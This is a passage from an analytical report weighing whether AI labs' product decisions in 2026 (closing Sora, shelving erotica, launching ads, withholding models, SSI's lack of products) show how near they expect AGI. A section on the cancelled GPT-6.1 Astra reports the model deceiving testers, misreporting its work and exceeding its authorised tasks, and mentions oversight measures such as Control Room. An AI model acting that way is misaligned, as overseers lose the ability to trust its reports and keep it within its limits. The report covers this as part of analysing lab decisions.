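Labs' spending suggests that customers' use of products is still a secondary source of training data. Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes recent progress partly to the billions of dollars spent on doctors, PhDs and other experts who write questions and example answers. Labs would have little reason to pay for this work if customers' ordinary use supplied the same material.

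### Sora as a source of data

Some people explained OpenAI's Sora app in the same way. CivAI's *Sora is helpful for AGI* argues that likes, views and comments would improve OpenAI's video models, just as feedback from ChatGPT's users improves its text, and that better video models would bring OpenAI closer to a simulator of the physical world. CivAI offers no evidence that OpenAI used the app's data for this.

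Viewers' likes don't reliably measure realism. Someone may like a video of a cat driving a bus because it is absurd, whether or not the bus turned the corner realistically. GPT-4o had the same problem, except that users' ratings rewarded flattery instead of entertainment. If OpenAI wanted to teach a model physics, it could pay people to compare two clips and pick the more realistic one. It could also train on recordings of real events, which obey the laws of physics. An app might still help OpenAI find scenes that users request and the model gets wrong.

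OpenAI's decision to close Sora also counts against this explanation. Axios reported that Sora's research team would continue to study world simulation for robotics. If that research had depended on a steady supply of the app's data, OpenAI would have had a reason to keep the app running at a loss. The closure suggests that by March 2026 OpenAI valued new data from Sora less than the chips and staff the app required. OpenAI may already have collected enough data, so the closure doesn't show that the data was worthless.

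### Skill-by-skill training and the case against near AGI

Patel takes the labs' spending on practice tasks as a sign that they don't expect models to learn on the job soon. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he compares models with people, who don't need a special training phase for every program they might use. People can also do useful work with today's robots by remote control after a little practice, but robotics companies have to collect examples from a thousand homes to teach a machine to pick up dishes.

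To illustrate what is missing, Patel describes a dinner with a biologist who had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher at the table said a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel thinks this misses the point, because it would make no sense to build a separate training programme for each laboratory's way of preparing slides, and then another for the next small task. Employees are valuable because they pick up hundreds of such skills from brief explanations and experience.

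One reply is that labs need only teach a model enough to do AI research, rather than every job, because many copies of it could then work out how to make models learn as people do. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that human researchers have failed to solve for most of a century. He adds that an automated researcher would not need to know how to make a consultant's PowerPoint slides, so the labs must have some other reason to pay for that training.

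Patel is right that the goal of automating research can't explain why labs train models to make slides, but the income from that skill can. Programming skills both bring in income and help automate research. Evidence that labs were spending a growing share of their training budgets on office skills with no use in research would make Patel's interpretation more likely.

Another reply is that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as web browsers, but objects that most jobs also depend on company-specific knowledge that no lab can teach in advance.

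Results from 2026 give some support to each side of this disagreement. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor turned a general model into a specialised programmer. Its main insight is that training should be large-scale and closely matched to the work the model will do. This supports Patel, since a system that learned as people do would need a much looser match. But the Tencent and Alibaba models learned from one company's engineers and then did better for outside users or on public tests, so some of what they learned carried over, although only to other programming.

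Cursor's five-hour update cycle is closer to learning on the job. But Composer needs billions of tokens of use for each update, while a new employee can learn from a single correction. The updates also go into a single model that all users share. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions for particular organisations, which would address Patel's point about company knowledge more directly. Patel had predicted that labs would release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

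The labs' revenue has grown faster than Patel seems to have expected. He thought that by 2030 AI models would start to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year without automating all office work. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of about $130 billion. Skill-by-skill training evidently makes money, so labs' use of it is weaker evidence of what they believe about AGI. But Patel notes that office workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. The two companies' sales are less than a hundredth of that, so they don't show that the models can do most office work.

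OpenAI's agents already do a lot of work even though they don't learn as people do, which gives some support to the idea that AI will automate research first. However, hours of work don't measure discoveries, and Patel doubts whether such agents could find a new way of learning.

He forecasts that AGI, which he defines as AI able to automate 95 percent of office jobs completely, will arrive within the next decade or two. Most or all of that range falls outside the five-year period this report counts as imminent.

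Patel's argument is also a problem for anyone who defends the labs' products as a source of data. The more a lab depends on logs from millions of users to teach its models ordinary tasks, the less those models resemble a person who learns from a few examples. A defender could answer that future models will learn directly from the jobs they do. Patel describes a version, suggested by Millidge, in which many agents work in different places and a central model combines what they learn. A lab pursuing that plan would need customers for its agents even if it thought AGI was close.

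## What happened to Sora, adult content and advertising

Newport based his case against OpenAI on Sora, erotica and the prospect of advertising. By the end of March 2026, six months after the Sora app came out, only advertising remained of the three. OpenAI's cuts are better evidence of its priorities than its launches, because a company can launch a product on a hopeful guess about demand but has to decide what it can do without when it runs short of chips. But a company might make the same cuts to prepare for selling shares as it would to prepare for AGI.

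### Sora's cost and closure

OpenAI showed its first Sora model in early 2024 and released the Sora app, with a newer model, at the end of September 2025. Users could put themselves into short videos, and OpenAI hoped the app would grow into a social network for sharing them. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, Axios reports, but people soon lost interest. Asplund (2026), in *Why Sora failed*, estimates that monthly downloads fell from about 3.3 million in November to 1 million in February. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the app grew to about one million users, then dropped to around 500,000 and never recovered.

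The Journal estimated that Sora cost around $1 million a day to run, while Asplund estimated $15 million. Asplund also estimated that each ten-second clip cost about $1.30 and took 40 minutes of a chip's time. At that price, $15 million would pay for about 11.5 million clips a day, or more than two for each of the roughly 5 million people who, by Asplund's count, used the app in a month, while $1 million would pay for about 770,000 clips, or one for every six or seven of those people. The lower estimate is more plausible because the app was losing users, though the higher one may be right for its busiest weeks.

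Even at the lower figure, making 770,000 clips a day at 40 minutes of chip time each would keep about 21,000 chips running around the clock, roughly half the smallest number that Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used to train GPT-4.5. But over a year, $1 million a day is less than 1 percent of the $50 billion that OpenAI committed to spend on compute in 2026, while $15 million a day would be about 11 percent. Developing video models was an additional cost. Some employees were surprised by how much compute Sora received when there was so little evidence of demand, according to a passage from the Journal that the technology site Thurrott quotes.

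Sora attracted one large partner, Disney, which agreed in December 2025 to license more than 200 of its characters for Sora videos and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating* reports that Disney had also agreed to become a major customer, building products with OpenAI's API and giving its employees ChatGPT.

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. It set 26 April as the closing date for the app and 24 September for the API, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. Disney's $1 billion investment fell through before any money had changed hands. If Sora cost $1 million a day to run, the lower estimate, that investment would have covered nearly three years, so a shortage of cash wouldn't explain the closure well. At $15 million a day, it would have lasted less than ten weeks.

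Fidji Simo's instruction to pause "side quests" in favour of coding and business users had come the week before. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* reports that she told staff the company was "orienting aggressively" towards products that make people more productive. In an internal note that Thurrott quotes, she wrote that OpenAI had spread itself across too many apps, which was slowing it down and lowering the quality of its work. OpenAI also retreated from Instant Checkout, which had let people buy things inside ChatGPT for about six months. By December 2026, however, it was selling an assistant called dots that could make purchases for its users.

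### Why OpenAI closed it

Altman attributed the closure to progress in research. In his first interview after the announcement, he said OpenAI needed to concentrate its compute on the next generation of "automated researchers and companies". He compared the closure to OpenAI's earlier decision to stop work on robotics and other promising projects to concentrate on GPT-3. He said something very big was about to happen again, and that he had not expected this "3 or 6 months ago".

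If Altman did become more confident over the winter, the hedging reading predicts that OpenAI would close Sora. But OpenAI launched the app about six months before the interview, when, by Altman's own account, he expected less from its next models than he did by the spring. This gives Newport's inference a little support, because someone can expect AGI within a few years and still be surprised by a winter of good progress.

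Brockman gave a more technical reason. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Kantrowitz quotes him as saying that OpenAI had "definitively answered" how far text models can go, and that they would lead to AGI. The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have line of sight to AGI* reports that he described Sora as "a different branch of the tech tree", and notes that researchers still dispute whether text is enough to reach AGI. On Brockman's account, OpenAI could drop Sora and still pursue AGI. His account also weakens the claim that Sora had been an important step towards AGI, at least in OpenAI's own view by that spring.

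The Wall Street Journal gives a more commercial explanation. According to Futurism's *Slopped Out*, OpenAI wanted Sora's compute for coding and business products based on its next model, code-named Spud. The Decoder, also relaying the Journal, says the decisive pressure was competition from Anthropic. OpenAI had just finished Spud's initial development, so it would soon need chips to run the model for customers.

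OpenAI also had reason to think those chips would earn more elsewhere. In January, Friar had written that the company's revenue "directly tracks available compute" and that more compute would have brought in customers and money faster, according to ITPro's *OpenAI CFO teases new money-making plans as AI giant targets 'practical adoption'*. Asplund writes that Sora had fallen behind video models from ByteDance, Google and Kuaishou, each of which owned a large video platform that supplied training data and an audience.

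The planned share sale was another reason to close the app. Users had made unauthorised videos of public figures, and celebrities' estates had complained. Axios points out that closing Sora removed a category of copyright and safety risk before OpenAI went public. According to The Information, OpenAI told staff the same day that Altman would hand over his oversight of safety and security to spend more time raising capital and securing data centres.

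These explanations overlap because a coding agent can earn money from customers and also write code for OpenAI's own experiments. Altman's phrase "automated researchers and companies" covers both uses. OpenAI would have wanted Sora's chips for Spud whether it expected AGI soon or was simply losing programmers to Anthropic.

OpenAI's decisions about video research are slightly more informative. If the company had stopped expecting AGI, we would expect it to have cut expensive research with no planned product. It canceled training runs for new video models, but those had been leading to a product. It continued the Sora team's robotics research on a smaller scale, with no consumer product planned. This is slight evidence against the view that OpenAI stopped expecting AGI, though robots could also become a business.

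Sora's poor performance makes its closure weak evidence about AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that when chips are short, a lab that expects AGI soon has a 95 percent chance of closing a failing video app, and any other lab has an 85 percent chance. If Sora's launch had lowered an observer's estimate that OpenAI expects AGI soon to 18 percent, the closure would raise it only to about 20 percent. If Sora had been popular and profitable, a lab that expected AGI soon might have been three times as likely as another lab to close it, and the estimate would have risen to about 40 percent.

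### Adult content

OpenAI never released its erotica feature. A shortage of compute was probably at most a minor reason, since a sexual text conversation uses about as much compute as any other.

In August 2025 the podcaster Cleo Abram asked Altman to name a decision that was good for the world but bad for winning the AI race. He said there were things OpenAI could do that would "juice growth" but conflict with its long-term goal of serving users' interests. When Abram pressed him for an example, he said that OpenAI hadn't put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT. In October he announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He defended the plan by saying that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world". 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality* recounts both episodes and describes the announcement as a cash grab by a company that was losing money.

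Altman did not exactly contradict himself, because an animated companion is different from written erotica. But in August his example of growth at the expense of long-term aims was sexual content, and two months later he was promising some. This suggests that OpenAI cared more about short-term growth that autumn than he had implied. It doesn't show whether OpenAI had lost confidence in AGI or needed money to pay for developing it.

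OpenAI planned the feature for December, delayed it to early 2026 and then shelved it indefinitely the same week it announced Sora's closure. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reports that engineers struggled to reliably undo the models' training to avoid sexual content. Models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out. Some employees couldn't see how the work fitted OpenAI's mission.

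The company's well-being advisers unanimously opposed the feature, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. The age-estimation system mistook about 12 percent of minors for adults. With 100 million underage users a week, that would have given about 12 million of them access.

Some investors also objected, asking why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Heise's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reports that OpenAI dropped the feature because of criticism from investors and resistance inside the company. These investors pushed OpenAI out of a consumer business because they thought it would earn too little for the trouble it caused, whereas Popst argued that investors push labs into such businesses. Any company with these lawyers, advisers and investors might have dropped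 the feature, whatever it expected from AGI.

### Advertising

Altman was once reluctant about advertising too, and in 2024 he called it a "last resort" for OpenAI's business. But in February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads with American users of ChatGPT's free version and its cheapest subscription, Go. It labels the ads and places them beneath ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) says that advertising doesn't influence those answers and that advertisers can't see private conversations.

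Less than two months after the launch, the ad business had more than 600 advertisers and a run rate above $100 million, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *OpenAI ad pilot surpasses $100M run rate within weeks of launch*. OpenAI cut prices as it expanded. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses*, reports that the price of a thousand views fell from $60 to $25 within weeks. In May OpenAI let small businesses buy ads without going through its sales staff, and on 31 August it announced a run rate of $1 billion. The business had at times seemed like an afterthought earlier in the year but no longer did, according to The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices*.

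In early December Friar said the run rate had reached $3 billion. That figure needs more care than the earlier ones because she based it on one day, Cyber Monday (30 November), when American retailers advertise unusually heavily. Revenue that day was about $8.2 million, which multiplied by 365 gives $3 billion. Friar said she did not want to oversell the number and that the business would need time to reach that level regularly, 聯合新聞網 reports. Before the holiday season the run rate had been $2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), or about $5.5 million a day.

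Advertising will bring in much less than $3 billion in 2026. If the run rate rose steadily between the announced figures and then stayed at $3 billion throughout December, the year's total would be about $0.9 billion, less than 3 percent of OpenAI's expected revenue. OpenAI told investors in April to expect $2.5 billion from ads this year, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026). Advertising is growing fast but is well behind that forecast, unless the forecast referred to a run rate.

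OpenAI had good reason to keep advertising when it closed Sora, because ads earn money from answers ChatGPT already gives. At $25 per thousand views, an ad earns 2.5 cents per view, so a Sora clip that cost $1.30 to make would need 52 ad views to cover its cost. A few popular clips would easily get that many, but many clips get hardly any. Asplund estimates that video takes about 100 times as much compute as text, which would put the cost of a text answer at a little over one cent, or about half of what one ad view earns. This comparison is rough because OpenAI now charges for most campaigns by clicks or results instead of views.

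Showing ads takes little compute, but serving free users takes much more. A lab that wanted every possible chip for research could limit free use much more strictly, and advertising gives OpenAI a reason to allow more of it. The decision to keep serving free users is therefore better evidence of how close OpenAI thinks AGI is than the decision to show them ads. But OpenAI served free users for more than three years before it sold any advertising, including periods when its leaders were publicly confident about AGI.

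Benji Shomair, who runs OpenAI's efforts to make money from ChatGPT, offers a different justification. AdExchanger reports that he told an advertising conference that OpenAI's mission "actually requires [us] to build an ad business". OpenAI's stated mission is to make sure that AGI benefits everyone. Shomair argued that this would require far more people to use ChatGPT than would ever pay for it, so someone else had to cover the cost.

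His argument is about distributing AI widely, not about paying to train it. It is compatible with any forecast of when AGI will arrive, since a company could want to give everyone access to AGI in 2028 or to a decent chatbot indefinitely. "Requires" is also too strong, because OpenAI could pay for free access with subscriptions or investors' money, as it had before, though ads do make free access less dependent on either. His job is to sell ads, so he has an obvious interest in connecting them to the mission.

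OpenAI's long-term forecast gives sceptics a better argument. The company told investors in April that advertising would bring in $100 billion a year by the end of the decade. Two months earlier, it forecast total revenue of $280 billion by 2030, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*. If OpenAI held both forecasts at once, it expected more than a third of its 2030 revenue to come from ads. A company that expected to have AI capable of most intellectual work by then might instead forecast that nearly all its revenue would come from selling that work.

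The forecast could still be compatible with AGI. Competition could make AI labour so cheap that access to a billion people's attention would be worth more than the labour itself. OpenAI may also have given investors the figures they were ready to believe, as Popst suggests. Shomair himself said it was hard to forecast more than six to 12 months ahead. Still, $100 billion is more than 30 times the Cyber Monday run rate, and OpenAI offered it as a plan for the years when some of its leaders say AGI may arrive.

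### What outsiders would need to know

The most useful missing fact is how OpenAI used Sora's chips after April 2026. Altman's account would look right if they went mainly to experiments and to agents working for OpenAI's researchers, but competition would be the better explanation if they went mainly to running Spud for programmers and companies. OpenAI has not published the share that went to either use, or said how many chips Sora used.

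A full list of what OpenAI cut that spring would also help show whether its main concern was the share sale. The known cuts are mostly consumer products, and cutting those suited researchers and investors equally well. Long-term research projects with no planned product would be better evidence, because a company concerned mainly with its share sale would be more likely to drop them. OpenAI kept its robotics work going on a smaller scale, but one project is too few to settle the question.

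Altman said he grew more confident between the autumn and the spring, but he said so after Sora closed, when he needed to explain the closure to disappointed users and partners. Internal forecasts written before Sora launched and again before it closed would show whether OpenAI's expectations changed before the closure. They might also show what OpenAI assumes AI will be able to do in 2030 in its advertising forecast.

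Some of the financial facts may come out sooner. Once OpenAI publishes its S-1, the filing should show how much the company spends on serving customers and on research. It may also give a full year's advertising revenue, which would replace an estimate based on a single Monday. It is less likely to show how much of the compute bill comes from free users, or what Sora earned before it closed.

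## Models that labs hold back, and a lab that sells nothing

OpenAI closed Sora to free chips for better models, then sold those models. Some people argue that a lab close to AGI would instead keep its best model for its own research and businesses. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic did hold back powerful models, but only for weeks or months, and both gave safety reasons. Delays this short don't suggest that either company was keeping AGI to itself. They also aren't strong evidence that AGI is far off, because competition could push even a lab that believes AGI is close to sell its best model.

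### When using a model is worth more than selling it

A lab gains by using scarce chips for its own work only if that work is worth more than serving customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in about $5.50 for each dollar it spent serving customers, so a dollar of compute spent on its own work would have had to produce something worth at least as much.

The best research may be worth far more than that. But a lab runs its most promising experiments first, and at some point serving another customer is worth more than running another experiment. The lab would stop selling altogether only if even its least useful experiment were worth more than serving a customer. That could happen if AI were speeding up AI research so much that every extra chip brought AGI noticeably closer.

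Withholding a new model costs a lab much less than ending all sales, because the lab can keep selling its previous model. Suppose the previous model brings in $1 billion a month and customers would pay 20 percent more for the new one. Withholding the new model then costs the lab $200 million a month in lost revenue, while ending all sales would cost it $1.2 billion. Withholding the model makes sense if the lab's own researchers gain more than $200 million a month from having it to themselves.

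How much a lab gains from being the only user of a model depends on the work the model does. A trader whose model interprets company results faster than anyone else's can make money on the stock market, but the profit shrinks as other traders get the same model. A model that drafts contracts stays useful however many law firms have it. AI research is more like trading, because a lab wants to be ahead of its rivals, who could use the same model to speed up their own research. Rivals can also train their models on the answers of a better one, a practice called distillation.

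For most other work, a lab has good reason to sell its models to other businesses instead of competing with them. A hospital or an insurer, for example, has licences, records and experienced staff that an AI company lacks. This reason to sell weakens as models improve, because an AI that could do most intellectual work would itself supply much of the missing expertise. The prediction that a lab would keep its best model to itself is therefore more plausible for AGI than for the models of 2026.

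### What rivals change

A lab that withholds a model is the only one with its abilities until a rival sells something as good. Let a be the extra value per month of keeping the model, t the number of months until a rival catches up, and F the lasting loss from customers who leave. Withholding pays if

a × t > F.

If a is $0.5 billion a month and F is $3 billion, the lab needs a lead of more than six months to gain from withholding a model. With a two-month lead, it would gain $1 billion and lose $3 billion. Rivals make withholding less attractive by shortening the lead, t, and by giving customers somewhere else to go, which raises F.

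The leading labs seem to be close together. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were nearly level on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities in November 2026. That comparison covers only models on sale, so one lab could still be well ahead with a model that nobody outside the lab has seen.

Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, an essay from the summer of 2026, argues instead that a lab with a narrow lead might do best to keep its newest model and build products that competitors can't match. The lab would give up little by not selling the model, because rivals will soon drive down its price. The essay describes OpenAI and Anthropic as having narrow leads. It argues that a lab with a long lead should sell its model at a high markup, and that labs with equal models should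 compete on the products they build with them.

This works only if a lab can build the products, launch them and win customers within a few months, then keep those customers after its lead has gone, even though they are used to switching. The essay also accepts that the plan would probably wreck a lab's API revenue just as the lab prepared to sell shares. Altman rejected the idea in an interview that week, saying of the technology, "I want to put that in everyone's hands". He would have had reason to reassure OpenAI's customers whatever he planned.

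The essay's argument doesn't depend on AGI. A lab could hold back a model because it wanted to sell accounting software, so even a clear case of this would not show that the lab expected AGI soon.

Labs might also avoid selling because competition would make it unprofitable for all of them. Suppose a service costs $10 million to set up, a single seller would earn $100 million, and several sellers would cut prices until each only covered its running costs. If all the labs sold, each would lose its $10 million, so they might prefer that nobody did. But each would also be tempted to become the only seller, so this restraint is unlikely to last. In practice the labs have competed, and Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade* describes an escalating price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

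The best-known account of a lab that keeps its best models is fictional. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which an invented company, OpenBrain, leads the field. In January 2027 OpenBrain withholds a model called Agent-2. It cites safety, but it really wants to focus on using the model for AI research. In July, after rivals come close to what it had in January, it releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of a later model. It keeps the stronger versions and continues to use them to speed up its research.

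The scenario makes the prediction specific enough to check, though it is not evidence that any real lab behaves this way. A lab following OpenBrain's path would have an internal lead of around six months, give safety as its reason for holding the model back, and sell something weaker in the meantime.

### Four models in 2026

The table compares the models that OpenAI and Anthropic restricted, postponed or cancelled in 2026, along with the one that OpenAI eventually released.

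| Model | Stated reason for the limits | Delay | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Two to five months until ordinary customers could use a successor | Selected organisations, from April |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical level of cyber capability | At least four weeks, approximately | Selected organisations from 3 September, then paying customers |
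| GPT-6.1 Astra | Acting beyond its authorised task and misreporting its work | Cancelled on 28 September | No customers |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical level of cyber capability | Launched seven weeks after that cancellation | Paying ChatGPT users and developers, from 17 November |

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that could use it to find and fix weaknesses in important software. They included Google and Microsoft, which build their own AI models. A company that wanted to keep a private advantage would be unlikely to share its best model with competitors, so Anthropic's stated reason for limiting access is credible. But Anthropic's shortage of chips could also have contributed to the decision, since a general launch would have increased demand for them.

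In June, Anthropic published a system card, or safety report, for two successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. These dates give the range of two to five months in the table. This is the longest delay of the four and the closest to the one in *AI 2027*, although OpenBrain didn't give its model to anyone outside the company and the US government.

OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety rules. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. On 1 September, Seetharaman reported for Reuters that OpenAI had found in tests that Astra was significantly more capable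 than GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model OpenAI then sold. So for at least a few weeks that summer, OpenAI had a much better model than its customers could use.

OpenAI then sold most of what it had. It described GPT-6 Astra as "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed" (OpenAI, 2026), which leaves open whether it had a better model it hadn't released. The public version was also weaker than the one OpenAI had tested. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, OpenAI limited it to defensive security work, such as checking code for flaws, and planned to let trusted users do more later. A lab can therefore say it has released a model while holding back some of what the model can do.

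### The cancelled Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is the most informative of these cases, because OpenAI gave up a launch it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it told users about its work.

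These faults would also make the model less useful inside OpenAI. A researcher who can't trust an agent's report of an experiment has to check the work, and an agent that ignores its limits is dangerous on a company's own machines. GPT-6.1 Astra therefore looks more like a failed product than a hidden asset. But Jain said OpenAI set a particularly high standard for models that it releases to users, so it may have accepted a lower one for supervised work by its own staff.

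The day after the cancellation, OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model at one-fifth the price of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI was then doing what *AI 2027* describes, selling a cheaper model while keeping a stronger one in-house. But GPT-6 Astra remained on sale, so customers were missing only one upgrade. If OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra sometime in October, the replacement reached customers about two and a half to seven weeks late.

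Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems that autumn and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. Hoarding does not easily explain a pause in training, because a pause delays the lab's own access to its next model as well as its customers' access. The pause fits a real concern about safety, or at least a wish to avoid another incident while regulators and investors were watching.

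### Selling a model that can help to build the next one

GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest test of whether a lab would keep a model for its research value. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), it is the first model OpenAI has released to the public that meets the company's High threshold for self-improvement, the ability to contribute to improving AI systems. A lab hoping for recursive self-improvement should be most reluctant to share this ability. But OpenAI included the model in its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans on the first day and charged developers 20 percent less per token than for GPT-6 Astra.

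OpenAI evidently thought the sales were worth more than being the only user. It may have judged that the model was helpful to researchers but not decisive, since High is the lower of the two main thresholds in its safety rules. It may also have believed that Anthropic had an equally good model, so that withholding its own would have given it little advantage. OpenAI's heavy losses were another reason to sell. Of these explanations, only the model's limited usefulness to researchers would be evidence about how close AGI is.

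The launch is evidence against the view that OpenAI already had AGI and was hiding it while selling older products. OpenAI could still have a better model internally. It wrote of its first "externally released" model at this level, so an internal model could have reached the level earlier. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that many of its employees use Sol, the cheaper of the two new models, as their default for technical and other tasks. Staff with access to a far better model would presumably use it, unless it was too slow or expensive for everyday work.

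The four cases best fit the funding reading, under which labs would withhold models only briefly unless internal use was worth more than selling them. They also fit the disbelief reading, under which labs would rarely withhold anything. Telling the two readings apart would require a case in which a lab withheld a reliable model for a long time while using it heavily itself, and no such case is known from 2026.

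### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that SSI said it would release no products until it had developed superintelligence, which is what sceptics say a company that believed AGI was close would do. SSI had about 20 employees in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each had more than 1,000.

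Investors have funded SSI even though it has no revenue. It raised $1 billion within four months of its launch, and then about $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $30 billion, six times its valuation the previous September. In July 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, announced a further investment. The two companies did not disclose the amount. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's figures of $5 billion for Nvidia's investment and $8 billion for SSI's total funding, but other reports put the total at $7 billion.

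Nvidia might have invested in SSI without expecting superintelligence soon, or at all, because the deal won it a customer from a competitor. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* notes that SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips and would now use Nvidia's.

SSI shows that a famous researcher can raise several billion dollars on a plan alone, which weakens the claim that every lab needs products to attract investors. But SSI took two years to raise $8 billion, which would pay for only about eleven weeks of Anthropic's compute at the third-quarter rate. SSI has never tried to fund training on the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic, so its example doesn't show that a lab could do so without selling anything.

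In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever argued that the gap between SSI and other labs was much narrower in research funding than in total funding, because the others had to spend much of their money on inference, sales staff and product features. The research gap still appears to have been wide. According to the accounts, OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.6 billion for research compute in 2025 alone, more than three times what SSI had raised in total by then.

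In the same interview, Sutskever said he might release something earlier than planned, because superintelligence might take a long time to build and because people would understand powerful AI better if they could see and use it. He also said that even a company aiming straight for superintelligence would release it gradually. He still saw the appeal of the original plan, which let researchers work without the compromises that labs make when they compete for customers.

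He also forecast that an AI able to learn as well as a person was five to 20 years away. Most of that range falls outside the period this report counts as imminent. His lab sells nothing, yet his forecast is longer than those of the leaders of several labs that sell a great deal. If selling products were a good sign that a lab expected AGI late, his forecast would more likely be the shorter one.

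SSI is a weak basis for a rule about all labs, because it is only one company and differs from the others in more than its lack of products. Sutskever has told associates that he has found a "different mountain to climb", and in July he described the research as a study of neglected aspects of how the brain works. A small team testing new ideas needs less compute, and therefore less money, than a lab that trains the largest models. SSI may have nothing to sell because its research has not produced a useful model yet.

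SSI is also young. It was two and a half years old in December 2026, and OpenAI took four and a half years to launch its first commercial product. Singh, again citing The Economist, reports that founders set up 29 research-focused AI companies over two years, and that fewer than 35 percent of them had released a commercial product. The founders of the rest can't all have the same AGI forecast, so the lack of a product often reflects a company's age and type of research.

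SSI's next steps will be more informative, because its costs are about to rise. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company expects ten times as much compute within a year. If the funding reading is right, a lab with much larger bills will look for customers. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first model might be close, but this was partly rumour, and there was no confirmed launch by early December. If SSI does start selling, it will have followed OpenAI's path, and the change alone would not prove that Sutskever had lost confidence.

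### Telling the reasons apart

A lab that holds back a model because it is dangerous should also limit its own staff's use. OpenAI did so to some extent with GPT-6.2 Astra. Infobae reports that before giving more employees access through Codex, its programming tool, the company tested the model's behaviour, isolated its research systems more strictly and built a central system, Control Room, that can stop the model's tasks. If OpenAI had restricted only its customers, it would be more likely that it held the model back to gain an advantage for itself.

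A shortage of compute should lead a lab to charge more, set up a waiting list or give each user less. OpenAI's price cut suggests that it had enough chips to sell GPT-6.2 Astra widely, although the model also uses fewer tokens for a given task and may be cheaper to run. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview is harder to judge, because the company was both short of chips and worried about misuse.

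A model held back for private advantage would at first look much like one held back for safety, and the lab could honestly give safety as its reason. But safeguards usually improve with work, so a delay for safety should end when they are ready. A lab protecting an advantage would keep finding reasons to wait while using the model more itself. It would lose less by waiting if its rivals waited too, which is one effect of the slower pace that Altman and Amodei called for in September.

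Outsiders could test this if labs disclosed the gap between their internal and public models. For each model, a lab would report when its staff began using it for ordinary work, when customers could use it, and its scores on the same tests as the best model then on sale. Safety reports are an obvious place for this, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) both have a section on internal deployment. A lab would also have to report models it never released, or the most revealing ones would be missing.

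Suppose that a lab held back one model for one month, the next for four and the one after for nine, and that its staff used each model more heavily than the last. The best explanation would then be that the lab was keeping the models for private advantage, particularly if the safeguards had been ready for most of that time. To tell what the lab expected, we would also need to know how its staff used the models. If they mainly built office software, the lab would be following Big Technology's strategy for a crowded market. If they mainly did AI research, and the lab passed up large sales to let them do so, that would be good evidence that it expected the research to produce valuable results soon.

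## What contracts, share sales and market prices imply about timing

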